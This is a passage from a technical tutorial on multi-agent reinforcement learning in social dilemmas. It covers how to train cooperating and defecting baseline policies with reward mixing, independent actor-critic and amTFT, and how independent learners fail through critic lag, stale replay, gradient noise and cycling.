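Changing the units of a game should not change who cooperates. With the weighted sum it doesn't, because multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies both the cost of 2 and the benefit of $4w$ by ten, and adding a constant to every payoff changes neither. The SVO penalty does depend on the units. The angle stays the same when payoffs grow tenfold, so the penalty shrinks relative to the reward unless $k$ also grows tenfold. McKee and colleagues needed different penalty strengths even for two rather similar games, 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup.

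*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of encouraging cooperation on a prisoner's dilemma and on a rescaled copy. A method in which agents learn to give each other incentives cooperated in the original but did worse in the copy. Inequity aversion failed in both. In their matrix, guilt removes greed only when its coefficient is above 1/3, the same threshold as in the running game, so a smaller coefficient could not have succeeded at any scale. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with a guilt weight of 0.05, but they applied it to smoothed rewards, which accumulate over many steps, so coefficients do not carry over between the two settings.

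Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE, a method in which agents exchange reward differences instead of fixed amounts. When one player in the running game exploits the other, and only the exploiter asks for an exchange, the two effectively swap their payoffs of 5 and -1, provided their recent averages match those payoffs. If all payoffs are multiplied by ten, the players swap 50 and -10 and have the same incentive to cooperate. This mechanism is rarely necessary for a pair of fixed baseline policies. It's simpler to settle the payoffs first and then choose the weight.

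Neural networks train better when rewards have a moderate size, so rewards often need scaling, which should come after the mixing. If the software first divides each agent's reward by that agent's own standard deviation, and the deviations differ, a nominal weight of 0.5 no longer has an effective value of 0.5. Every agent's raw reward should also be stored separately because, as *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) points out, one can always combine individual rewards into a team reward but cannot recover them from the total. Comparisons between runs should use the raw rewards too, since an agent with a weight of 1 gets a larger training reward than a selfish agent for the same play.

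The defector is trained on individual reward, which is a weight of 0. For the cooperator, a sensible search tries a few weights between 0 and 1 and takes the smallest that suffices. *SocialJax* picks the smallest weight that reaches 95% of the best return. By that rule, Coop Mining needs 0.25, while Coins, Clean Up, Mushrooms and the Arena need 0.5. Harvest: Closed and Harvest: Partnership need 0.75, and Harvest: Open and Gift Refinement need a common reward. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. At 0.75, Harvest: Open has a return of 393 with a standard deviation of 21, and it would have needed 399 to pass.

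A small weight on the partner's payoff makes the agent's own reward easier to distinguish, which helps with credit assignment. But the smallest weight that worked once may not be reliable. Willis and colleagues found that agents could learn to cooperate with slightly less sharing than the estimate required, but they learned more slowly and might still end up in a selfish equilibrium. In the running game, 0.75 is a better choice than 0.51 for a cooperator that has to serve as a fixed reference. Both weights satisfy the formula, but 0.75 produces a gradient 25 times as large and still gives the agent's own payoff more weight than the partner's.

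## Training each agent with its own actor and critic

The simplest way to train on these rewards is independent actor-critic, in which each agent has its own actor and critic and treats the other agents as part of the environment. When the algorithm is PPO, this is called independent PPO (IPPO). Training a pair of baseline policies takes two runs, one for the cooperators and one for the defectors.

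### The procedure

These steps adapt the independent actor-critic algorithm in Amato's introduction. They replace the team reward with each agent's own training reward, and single-step updates with PPO's batch updates.

1. Set up two runs that differ only in the reward. Use the same game, networks, discount factor, amount of training and random seeds in both. In the defecting run, every agent has an orientation weight of 0. In the cooperating run, every agent has the same positive weight, such as 0.75 in the running game.
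2. Give each agent a new actor and a new critic. Don't carry a critic over from one run to the other.
3. Let the agents play a batch of games with their current policies. At every step, record each agent's observation, its action, the probability its policy gave that action, and its raw reward.
4. Mix the raw rewards into each agent's training reward.
5. Compute the temporal-difference errors with each agent's own critic, then work backwards through each game to turn them into advantages.
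6. Update each actor, within PPO's limit, so that actions with positive advantages become more probable. Most implementations add a small entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying somewhat random so that the agent keeps trying alternatives.
7. Update each critic towards the returns that its agent received.
8. Discard the batch and return to step 3. The other agents have just changed too, so the old games show partners that no longer exist.
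9. Stop after a fixed amount of training, the same for both runs, provided that the raw returns and a direct measure of cooperation have levelled off. Then freeze the actors. The critics play no part in choosing actions.

In *SocialJax*, a true-or-false setting switches between individual and common reward. Its configuration for Clean Up runs 256 copies of the game for 1,000 steps each per batch and trains on each batch twice. Training lasts 300 million steps, or about 1,170 batches. For the direct measure in step 9, *SocialJax* counts the river tiles that agents clean in Clean Up and the coins of their own colour that they collect in Coins.

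There is more reason to expect the cooperative run to level off than the defecting one. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that selfish learners may never converge, whereas agents trained on the sum of their rewards are equivalent to one learner controlling both players, so the usual convergence guarantees apply. This equivalence requires each agent to give the other's reward a weight of exactly 1, because at 0.75 their objectives still differ slightly. According to Amato, the guarantee also requires the agents to update at the same moment on the same games, and it covers convergence only to a local optimum, which no small change to the policies would improve.

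Step 5 usually relies on generalised advantage estimation, or GAE, which combines the errors from many steps:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\hat{A}_{t+1}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls the weight given to later errors. The estimate uses only the current error when $\lambda$ is 0, and equals the actual discounted return minus the critic's prediction when $\lambda$ is 1.

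The choice of $\lambda$ can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose a selfish agent plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat with $\gamma = 0.9$, and its critic values every situation at 30, the value of permanent mutual cooperation. The agent defects once and then cooperates again, so it receives 5, then -1, then 3 in every later round. The first temporal-difference error is $5 + 27 - 30 = 2$, the second is $-1 + 27 - 30 = -4$, and the rest are zero. The defection's estimated advantage is therefore 2 with $\lambda = 0$, which makes defection more probable, but $2 - 0.855 \times 4 = -1.42$ with $\lambda = 0.95$, which makes it less probable.

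Step 4 adds the partner's reward to the training reward, which changes both the advantage and what the critic learns. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) instead leaves the reward and critic unchanged and adds a social term to the advantage. This term changes the expected policy gradient only if it depends on the agent's action; otherwise it acts only as a variance baseline. Changing the reward is simpler for baseline policies, because the critic then estimates the same quantity that the actor is trained to increase.

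Either way, a cooperator usually needs its partner's reward during training. Mohamed and colleagues avoid this by having each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it observes happening to others. Their best agents matched agents that had the true rewards in Clean Up and in Escape Room, where someone must take a penalty to pull a lever so that others can leave. In Commons Harvest, agents with the true rewards still earned the highest total. A simulator normally provides the true rewards, so there's little reason to estimate them when training baseline policies in one.

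### Memory and the discount factor

In the tit-for-tat example, a better critic would have solved the problem without a high $\lambda$. The situation just after a defection is worth $-1 + 27 = 26$, so the first error is $5 + 23.4 - 30 = -1.6$. But a critic can give that situation a different value only if its input includes what just happened.

The actor has the same limitation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) shows that a policy without memory can sustain only the equilibrium of a single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. One bit of memory is enough to sustain cooperation but doesn't guarantee it. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium however much the agents remember.

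These results concern selfish agents that cooperate because they expect retaliation. A baseline cooperator instead cooperates because of its reward, and is meant to do so whatever its partner did last, so forgetting the partner's behaviour is harmless or even useful. But an agent with a small field of view may still have to remember other things, such as where the river was dirty. Amato warns that policies based only on the current observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. A recurrent network is often necessary for competent play, but it also lets the agent learn unwanted conditional behaviour.

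The discount factor determines whether the threat of retaliation gives a selfish agent a reason to cooperate. Against tit-for-tat in the running game, one defection gains 2 now and loses 4 in the next round, so cooperating is better if $4\gamma > 2$, or $\gamma > 0.5$. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) notes that defecting is best at every discount factor against a partner that always cooperates or always defects.

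Using a low discount factor to get a reliable defector would also make the agent incompetent in a long game. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value. With 0.98 it keeps 13%, and with 0.4 practically nothing, so the agent couldn't learn to plan that far ahead. It is safer to keep the discount factor high in both runs and make sure the defector's training partners don't retaliate.

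### Sharing parameters between agents

IPPO implementations often share one actor network and one critic network among all the agents in a run. Every agent's experience trains the shared networks, and agents can still act differently because they observe different things. Amato notes that the impressive IPPO results come from versions with shared networks, which are not strictly independent. In *SocialJax*, shared and separate networks learned almost identically and took about the same time to train.

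Sharing one network can fail when agents have to do different things in similar situations. *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compared separate and shared networks in two simple team games, one rewarding agents for choosing different actions and the other for choosing the same action. With 16 agents, separate networks scored 0.64 in the first game and 0.07 in the second, while a shared network scored 0.06 and 1.00. Telling the shared network which agent it was controlling raised its score in the first game only to 0.13, because updates that suited one agent often conflicted with updates that suited another. Clean Up needs some agents to clean while others eat, so both separate and shared networks are worth trying there.

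Sharing a network may also make cooperation more fragile. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) had 900 agents, all using a single network, play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a grid. Cooperation collapsed as the agents explored more. Splitting the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, reduced the problem. The study used deep Q-learning, so the result may not carry over to actor-critic methods.

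The cooperating and defecting runs should never share a critic. Suppose the partner defects and each learner cooperates half the time. The selfish learner gets -1 or 1, averaging 0, while a learner on common reward gets 4 for cooperating or 2 for defecting, averaging 3. A critic trained on both would predict 1.5. In the cooperating run, the reward of 2 for defecting would then be 0.5 above the critic's prediction, even though it is 1 below that run's average, and the update would make defection more probable.

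*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) analyses the same kind of error when one actor learns in several environments with different average rewards. An update can make an action less probable even though it is the best one in every environment. In a one-round game this only adds noise, but over many steps it can mislead the actor, as any inaccurate critic can.

### Choosing the training partner

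In one round of the running game, a selfish learner learns to defect whatever its partner does. In a longer game, the partner affects which situations the learner practises in, so the same selfish reward can produce quite different defectors.

The standard choice is self-play, where every agent in the run is selfish and learns at the same time. Wang and colleagues trained defectors this way for Fruit Gathering, their version of Gathering, using a weight of 0 for both agents. They trained cooperators with a weight of 0.5 for both. A defector from self-play has practised competing for resources, so it suits a payoff matrix or a Schelling diagram. It can also serve as the punishing half of a conditional strategy, where it has to compete against another defector. However, it may have met few cooperators late in training and may not exploit them very well.

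By contrast, training against a frozen cooperator makes the learner a specialist at exploiting that policy, which is useful for measuring how much a cooperator can lose. But the learner never learns to compete, so it may be a poor defector against opponents that fight back.

A third option is a partner that has learned to yield. In Wang and colleagues' Apple-Pear game, one agent gets 1 for an apple and 0.5 for a pear, and the other gets the reverse. To make the first agent a defector, they trained both agents on a single reward with a weight of 0.75 on the first agent's payoff and 0.25 on the second's. A pear adds $0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.375$ to this reward if the first agent takes it but only 0.25 if the second does, so the second agent learns to leave both fruits alone. Ignoring the small cost of moving, this happens whenever the first agent's weight is above 2/3. They avoided weights of 1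 and 0 because an agent with no weight on its own payoff stops collecting fruit, which also harms its partner's learning.

The resulting agent takes everything when nobody resists. It can show how much a cooperator loses to a greedy partner, but it is poorly prepared to compete against an opponent that resists, and its reward was never purely selfish. A defector that has to face unknown opponents probably needs self-play first, then more training against a mixture of frozen cooperators and frozen defectors.

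That mixture shouldn't include partners that respond to how they are treated. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents with independent A2C and a recurrent network on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Their payoffs are those of the running game after subtracting 1 and halving. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple opponents whose random probabilities of cooperating depended on the previous round, without being told which kind it was facing. The learners came to cooperate with each other, even though each was rewarded only for its own payoff.

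When Weis and colleagues removed the random opponents, or told the agents who their opponent was, the agents fell back to mutual defection. Their explanation is that varied, unlabelled opponents teach an agent to adapt during a game, and an agent that adapts is open to extortion. They tested this by freezing an adaptive agent and training a new learner against it. With A2C, the new learner earned about 1.25 a round, more than the 1 available from mutual cooperation. When two extorters played each other, they at first pushed each other towards cooperation, though some A2C runs later slid back to defection. So a selfish reward isn't enough to train a defector if the agent has memory and its partners are varied.

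Cooperators cause fewer problems, because a high enough weight favours cooperation with any partner. However, they usually train with other cooperators and can behave oddly with unfamiliar partners. In the Harvest: Open game of *SocialJax*, cooperators picked even fewer apples when a defector was present, while the defector took the last apples in each patch. Adding a few frozen defectors to the cooperators' training run would let them practise this situation without changing what they are rewarded for.

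### Lerer and Peysakhovich's two policies

In 2017, Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent by training policies through self-play under two reward schedules. Each agent received its own payoff under the selfish schedule and the sum of both agents' payoffs under the cooperative one.

The researchers used two games, Coins and a variant of the Atari game Pong. Coins has the same rewards as the *SocialJax* version and is played on a 5-by-5 board with at most one coin at a time. Each game had a small chance of ending at every step and lasted 500 steps on average. In the Pong variant, a player who scores gains 1 and the opponent loses 2, so every point reduces the total by 1 and the best joint result is that nobody scores.

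They trained with A2C on Coins and with A3C on Pong. The table sets both beside the current *SocialJax* settings for Clean Up.

| | Coins, A2C | Pong variant, A3C | Clean Up, IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0005, declining |
| Advantage estimate | One step | 20 steps | GAE, $\lambda = 0.95$ |
| Batch or parallel copies | 32 games | 38 threads | 256 copies |
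| Length of training | 40,000 games | 38,000 games | 300 million steps |

In Coins, the network received a grid showing the positions of the two agents and any coin. Its convolutional layers, which pick out patterns in a grid, fed both the actor and the critic. The researchers normalised the advantages before updating the actor, so the larger rewards of the cooperative schedule did not produce larger policy updates. In Pong, the agents learned from the screen image and its difference from the previous frame. The researchers left out the recurrent layer because they found it unnecessary.

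The experiments included 100 replicates for Coins and 18 for Pong. In Coins, selfish agents learned to pick up every coin, while agents trained on the summed reward learned to take only coins of their own colour. In Pong, selfish agents tried to score, while cooperative agents hit the ball gently back and forth.

Each Coins run lasted about 20 million steps. *SocialJax* now runs a billion steps of its own version of Coins within three hours on one GPU, so 20 million steps would take less than four minutes.

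### Joining them into a tit-for-tat agent

The agent built from these policies, called approximate Markov tit-for-tat or amTFT, starts by cooperating and keeps a running account of how much its partner has gained by deviating. After each action $a_2$ by the partner in state $s$, it adds a debit:

$$D = Q_2(s, a_2) - Q_2(s, \pi_2^C(s))$$

$Q_2$ is the partner's expected payoff, assuming both players cooperate from the next step on. $\pi_2^C(s)$ is the action the cooperative policy would have chosen for the partner. When the accumulated debit $W$ exceeds a threshold, the agent switches to its defecting policy for $k$ turns. It chooses $k$ so that the partner's loss from the punishment is greater than $\alpha W$, where $\alpha$ is a constant above 1. It then clears the account and cooperates again.

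In the running game with $\gamma = 0.9$, defecting on a cooperator has a debit of 2. If the threshold is 1 and $\alpha$ is 1.5, the punishment must make the partner lose more than 3. The partner loses 2 from one turn of mutual defection and $2 + 0.9 \times 2 = 3.8$ from two, so $k = 2$. Discounted to the moment of defecting, that loss is $0.9 \times 3.8 = 3.42$, which outweighs the gain of 2.

Unlike tit-for-tat, amTFT returns to cooperation even if the partner defected throughout the punishment. A permanent defector can therefore exploit it repeatedly. With these settings amTFT earns -1, 1 and 1 in each cycle of three rounds, an average of 1/3, compared with -1 for a pure cooperator and 1 for a pure defector. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest increasing $\alpha$ after every punishment to limit these losses.

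A high threshold prevents the agent from punishing its partner over small estimation errors, but it lets the partner cheat a little without being punished. A high $\alpha$ deters defection more strongly but increases the loss from each mistaken punishment.

The debit depends on payoffs rather than on whether the partner took the expected action. If the partner takes a different route to its own coin and nobody gains or loses, the expected debit is zero. This matters for trained policies because two competent cooperators rarely make exactly the same moves.

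The method assumes that cooperative policies from different runs work together. This assumption fails in games where players must first agree on one of several ways to cooperate. The calculation of $k$ also assumes that defecting is the partner's best reply during the punishment. Where this is doubtful, Lerer and Peysakhovich propose training another agent against a partner that defects for $k$ turns and then cooperates, with $k$ visible to the learner, and using that agent's value instead.

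### Defections missing from the training data

A critic from the cooperative run can't reliably estimate the debit because it learns only from games between two cooperators. In Coins, these agents never take each other's coins, so the training data contain no examples of what happens when one does, which is the case amTFT needs to evaluate.

The running game shows how large the error can be. Suppose a table of action values starts at zero and learns only from permanent mutual cooperation. The value of cooperating rises to 30, but the value of defecting stays at 0 because nobody ever defects. If the partner now defects, its debit is $0 - 30 = -30$ instead of 2, and amTFT would count the defection as a sacrifice. A neural network's estimate wouldn't stay at zero, but it would be an extrapolation that no data corrects. Even small errors matter because the agent sums the debits, so a bias of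 0.05 per step adds up to 25 over a 500-step game.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's main solution was to simulate the consequences with rollouts. When the partner does something unexpected, the agent runs a batch of simulated games from the current state. Half start with the partner's actual action and half with the action the cooperative policy would have chosen. Both players then follow their cooperative policies for a fixed number of turns. The debit is the difference in the partner's average reward between the two halves. Rollouts don't use a critic, so missing training data can't distort the result. The method requires a lot of computation during play and a simulator that can start from any state. The simulations also have to be long enough to include the effects of the action.

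As an alternative, they trained the missing estimates separately. They froze the cooperative policy and collected new games in which one player mixed cooperative, defecting and random behaviour while its partner kept cooperating. They used these games to train an action-value network off-policy, meaning on actions that the policy being evaluated would not have taken. The target for each action is the reward it earned plus the discounted value of cooperating afterwards. For the defection in the running game, this gives $5 + 0.9 \times 30 = 32$, and subtracting the value of cooperating, 30, gives the correct debit of 2. In Coins, the retrained network was accurate enough to maintain cooperation, though not as efficiently as rollouts.

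### A fresh learner against each fixed policy

In their last experiment, Lerer and Peysakhovich froze one player in Coins as a "teacher" and trained a new selfish agent against it. The teacher used the cooperative policy, the defecting policy or amTFT.

The learner figured out how to exploit the cooperative teacher. It also learned to grab every coin against the defecting teacher, but much more slowly, because the trained defector reached the coins before a beginner could collect any. This is a practical reason not to start training a new agent against an already trained defector. The learner came to cooperate with amTFT, and both players got higher payoffs than with either of the other teachers.

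The learner's reward was selfish in all three cases, so the differences came from the partner. The agent that cooperated with amTFT was not rewarded for its partner's payoff, so it would have had no incentive to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. It would therefore make a bad baseline cooperator, even though it cooperated during training.

The researchers also tried the experiment in Pong, without success. The threat of punishment works there only if the learner gives enough weight to distant rewards, and A3C was unstable under those conditions.

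## How independent learners go wrong in mixed-motive games

Several failures can produce the same training curve, in which cooperation collapses or never appears, but they need different remedies. If an agent's gradient is mostly noise, a larger batch may help but a higher orientation weight won't. The reverse is true if its reward favours defection. Some failures affect only one of the two baseline policies.

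### The pull towards defection

In one round of the running game, a selfish learner's gradient points towards defection whatever its partner does. Repeating the game makes retaliation possible, so cooperation can pay, but only against a partner that reacts strongly enough. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability $x$ after the learner cooperates and $y$ after it defects. Cooperating costs the learner 2 now and raises its expected payoff in the next round by $4(x-y)$, so it is worthwhile only if

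$$4\gamma(x-y) > 2$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $x$ must exceed $y$ by more than 0.56. A new policy hardly reacts to its partner's moves, so $x - y$ starts near zero and both agents learn to defect before either learns to reciprocate.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this with REINFORCE, which has an actor but no critic. The policies' only input was both players' actions in the previous round, set to mutual cooperation at the start. Each game had a 0.05 probability of ending after every round. Each player received 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, $w$ for defecting on a cooperator and $-1.5w$ for cooperating with a defector. They tested $w$ at 0.5, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.9. Agents cooperated reliably only at 0.5, where the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. The other three games do have cooperative equilibria that these policies could represent, such as grim trigger, which here means cooperating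 only after mutual cooperation.

The test is harsh in one respect, because the sucker's payoff gets worse as the temptation rises. At $w = 1.3$, a player gains only 0.3 by exploiting a cooperator but loses 1.95 by cooperating with a defector. A milder sucker's payoff might have made cooperation more likely. Lerer and Peysakhovich also describe cooperation as the dominant action at $w = 0.5$, but their stated payoffs make that game a Stag Hunt, in which cooperating in a single round is better than defecting only if the partner cooperates more than 60% of the time.

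Unlike independent learners, evolutionary models of the repeated game often reach cooperation, and Lerer and Peysakhovich explain why. A few tit-for-tat players can invade a population of defectors, because each loses only one round to a defector and gains many rounds of cooperation when it meets another tit-for-tat player. A gradient learner changes in small steps alongside a single partner, so it has no other tit-for-tat player to meet.

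Noise and bad critics can't fully explain why independent learners defect. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) includes a version of the experiment with exact gradients, which require neither sampling nor an estimated critic. Naive learners, which follow their own gradient as if their partner's policy were fixed, still learned to defect in every situation. Altmann and colleagues point out that critics, variance baselines and entropy bonuses all leave an agent maximising its own return.

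Language models start out more cooperative, but they also learn to defect. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models with a multi-agent form of GRPO. Instead of a learned critic, this policy gradient method uses the average return of similar games as a baseline to reduce variance. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, every model's payoff started above the payoff for mutual defection and gradually fell to it.

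The game Trust-and-Split shows how independent learners go wrong in conversation. Two players divide some coins, and each holds a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages and then propose how many coins to take. Selfishly trained agents told the truth about their hands, then asked for all the coins.

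Piche and colleagues also trained cooperators for this game, using the sum of both players' rewards, which gave them cooperating and defecting baseline policies made from language models. Two cooperators earned 49.9 each per round, and two defectors earned 27.5 each. In a mixed pair, the cooperator earned 17.5 and the defector 50.6. These payoffs satisfy the usual inequalities for a prisoner's dilemma, but greed (the gain from defecting against a cooperator) is only 0.7, while fear (the loss from cooperating against a defector) is 10. Selfish training still ended in mutual defection.

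Giving agents a way to punish each other doesn't necessarily make them cooperate. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), agents playing Coins could fine their partner by giving up some of their own reward. Independent A2C agents never learned to use the fine effectively and kept taking each other's coins. The paper's method did produce cooperation. It trains a network to recognise the partner's most harmful actions, fines those actions automatically, and fines less often when fining doesn't reduce defection. A full fine is 1.1, slightly more than the 1 an agent gains from a stolen coin, so the method works by changing which action earns more reward.

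When this failure occurs, cooperation falls smoothly in nearly every seed, and returns settle at the value of mutual defection. If cooperation returns when the orientation weight is raised above the switching point and nothing else is changed, the reward was the cause. The defector is trained to reach this outcome. It is a problem for the cooperator, and only arises there if the weight is too low or the reward leaves fear in place, as a guilt penalty does.

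### The critic's moving target

An independent critic learns how much reward to expect while the other agents keep changing. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, describe the environment as non-stationary from each agent's point of view, because the same action in the same state can lead to different results from one week of training to the next. In one round of the running game, a selfish agent's action values depend on its partner as follows:

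| | Partner cooperates 90% of the time | Partner cooperates 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Value of cooperating | 2.6 | -0.6 |
| Value of defecting | 4.6 | 1.4 |

Defecting is better by 2 in both columns, but a critic with outdated estimates can rank cooperating higher. Suppose the critic estimates a separate value for each action, and both estimates were accurate when the partner mostly cooperated. The partner then turns to defection while the agent is mostly defecting. The estimate for defecting soon falls to 1.4 because the agent keeps defecting, but the estimate for cooperating stays near 2.6. Cooperating now looks better by 1.2, and the actor shifts towards it until the agent has been exploited often enough to correct the estimate.

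A critic that estimates only state values is safer in a one-round game, where it serves only as a baseline to reduce variance. In longer games, its outdated values can bias the actor's updates, though a $\lambda$ close to 1 in generalised advantage estimation reduces the risk.

The size of the problem depends on the orientation weight $w$. When the partner's cooperation falls from 0.9 to 0.1, both action values fall by $0.8(4-2w)$, which is 3.2 for a selfish agent, 2 at a weight of 0.75 and 1.6 under common reward. The fall is smaller for cooperators because a partner that stops cooperating saves the cost of 2, and a cooperator's reward includes part of that saving. A lagging critic can therefore harm both baseline policies, but in this game the defector's critic has a larger error to correct.

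When the critic lags behind a changing partner, its error jumps soon after the partner's behaviour changes, and the agent's own policy then fluctuates. Freezing the partner's policy is a good test for this lag. The critic should then catch up and the agent's policy should recover, whereas an agent whose reward favours defection will keep defecting. If lag is the problem, smaller actor updates or extra critic updates should help.

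### Old experience describes old partners

Some learners store past games in a replay memory and train on them repeatedly, long after their partners' behaviour has changed. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem with independent deep Q-learning in StarCraft battles. They note that independent learners often work well without a replay memory, provided each can gradually track the others, which stored experience makes much harder.

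In the running game, stale data can change which action looks best to a conditional cooperator, but not to a selfish agent, for whom defecting always earns 2 more than cooperating. With a guilt weight of 0.5, a conditional cooperator does better by cooperating only if its partner cooperates more than two thirds of the time. Suppose 80% of the stored games come from a period when the partner cooperated 90% of the time, and the rest from a recent period when it cooperated 10% of the time. The average cooperation rate in memory is 74%, so the agent learns to cooperate with a partner that now defects 90% of the time.

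Foerster and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, importance sampling, weights each stored step by the current probability of the other agents' recorded actions, divided by the probability of those actions when the step was stored. In the example, an old step in which the partner cooperated gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and one in which it defected gets 0.9/0.1, or 9. The weighted average is correct, but it depends so heavily on a few steps with large weights that a hundred old steps carry about as much information as 12 new ones. The correction is exact only when agents see the full state.

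The second remedy gives the value network a "fingerprint", a small extra input indicating the data's age. The network can then learn different values for different stages of training instead of averaging over them. The StarCraft agents shared a reward, so stale replay can disrupt learning even when agents have no conflict of interest.

A2C and PPO largely avoid the problem of stale data by discarding each batch after use. The problem matters for off-policy actor-critic methods and for anyone who adds a replay memory to train on fewer new games. It can harm both the cooperative and defecting baselines in long games, since both have to respond to where their partners go and what they take. An affected critic fits its stored data well but predicts new games badly, so comparing its error on the two can reveal the problem.

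Piche and colleagues kept earlier versions of their agents and sometimes used them as opponents in new games. This differs from storing old games because the training data were always fresh. In one of their negotiation games, removing these opponents from the full method lowered the average reward from 111 to 83, about what greedy agents earn.

### Noise from the other agents

The other agents' random choices also affect an agent's reward, which makes credit assignment harder. Lowe and colleagues illustrate how bad this can get with an example that has no conflict at all. Each of $N$ agents chooses action 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they all receive a reward of 1 if everyone chooses 1. The gradient estimate from one round, for agent $i$, is

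$$R\,(2a_i - 1)$$

$R$ is the reward and $a_i$ the agent's action. Unless everyone happens to choose 1, the reward is zero and nobody learns anything. The probability of a useful update is therefore $0.5^N$, which is 25% for two agents and 0.8% for seven. (Lowe and colleagues state the result for a reward that also pays when everyone chooses 0, but their proof uses the version here. With the other reward, the true gradient at the starting point is zero, so no direction is correct.)

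In this example, the variance of the gradient estimate shrinks as the number of agents grows, because most estimates are exactly zero. Lowe and colleagues acknowledge this, but people often cite the example as evidence that the variance grows. The average gradient shrinks faster than the standard deviation, so the signal gets weaker relative to the noise. Two agents need to average over 3 rounds for the signal to be as large as the noise, and seven agents need 127.

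The growth is exponential because the reward requires everyone to act correctly at once. It is much slower when payoffs add up across partners. In a version of the running game with more players, every cooperator gives 4 to each of the others. If the others cooperate half the time, each adds 4 to the variance of the agent's payoff, while the agent's own choice still changes that payoff by 2. Learning with six partners therefore takes about six times as many rounds as learning with one.

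*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proved a bound with the same linear growth. Using the other agents' sampled actions in a gradient estimate, instead of averaging over those actions, adds variance at most proportional to the number of other agents. The proof assumes a shared reward and critics that give exact values, so it covers the noise from exploration but not the errors of a critic that is still learning.

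Noisy feedback can ruin training even when the agents share a goal. In one of Lowe and colleagues' tests, a speaker saw which of three landmarks was the target and had to tell a listener where to go. After 25,000 episodes, actor-critic agents trained without access to each other's actions reached the target only 17% of the time. The listener had learned to ignore the speaker and walk to the middle of the landmarks. Lowe and colleagues attribute the failure to the speaker being penalised whenever the listener walks the wrong way, even if the speaker gave the right signal.

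Piche and colleagues found a similar problem in language models. Returns in Trust-and-Split depend on the hands the players are dealt and on what they say and propose. The researchers reduced the noise by playing several complete games with the same random seed and comparing each return with the average of the others. Without this grouping, their method's average reward was 27 instead of 41, and the agents improved little on their starting model.

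A noisy run produces flat or erratic curves that differ a lot between seeds. One way to check for noise is to freeze all the policies, collect two separate batches and compare their gradients. If noise is the problem, the gradients will point in unrelated directions, and larger batches should help. If the reward favours defection, both gradients will point towards defection. Noise usually affects the cooperator more than the defector, because the cooperator's training reward also includes the other agents' rewards.

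### Learning that never settles

Even with exact gradients and no noise, two learners can keep adjusting to each other indefinitely without converging. The standard example is matching pennies, where one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by not matching. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues, 2018) includes plots of the learning dynamics in which the policies cycle around this equilibrium while their average over time approaches it.

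For two players with two actions and no memory, one can work out when this happens. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that each player chooses its first action, and suppose there is an equilibrium $(p^*, q^*)$ in which both players randomise. With very small gradient steps on the probabilities themselves, the policies change at the rates

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = a\,(q - q^*), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = b\,(p - p^*)$$

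The payoffs determine $a$ and $b$. If these have opposite signs and the learning steps are infinitesimal, $|b|(p-p^*)^2 + |a|(q-q^*)^2$ stays constant, so the policies circle the equilibrium and never reach it. With steps of a realistic size, the policies spiral outward. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and -1, $a$ is 4 and $b$ is -4, and a learning rate of 0.01 increases the distance from equilibrium by 0.08% per update. If $a$ and $b$ have the same sign, the players almost always move away from the mixed equilibrium and end up playing fixed actions.

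Two agents with the same reward formula in a symmetric game have $a = b$, so they cannot cycle this way. The running game has no mixed equilibrium for selfish agents, and its gradients point steadily towards mutual defection. Cycling is a greater risk in games with more actions, with memory, or with players in different roles. Lowe and colleagues saw rewards oscillate in a game where two agents exchange a secret message while a third tries to read it.

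Srinivasan and colleagues proved a regret bound for a form of actor-critic learning in two-player games where the rewards sum to zero. Each policy must be a table with a separate entry for every state and action, and the method must project it back to valid probabilities after each update. The learning rate must shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ at iteration $k$ and also depend on how likely the players are to reach each state. Under these strict conditions, a player's total regret after $K$ iterations grows no faster than $\sqrt{K}$. Regret is the difference between what the player earned and what the best single policy would have earned against the same opponents.

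Average regret therefore falls to zero, and in a two-player zero-sum game this makes the players' average policies approach an equilibrium, though their final policies may still cycle. The guarantee does not extend to social dilemmas, where the total payoff varies, and low regret would not solve the dilemma anyway. An agent that always defects in a one-round prisoner's dilemma has no regret, because no other policy would have earned more against the same partner. Changing the incentives does not ensure convergence either. Altmann and colleagues, whose agents exchange rewards to make cooperation worthwhile, say that their method does not guarantee that learning converges.

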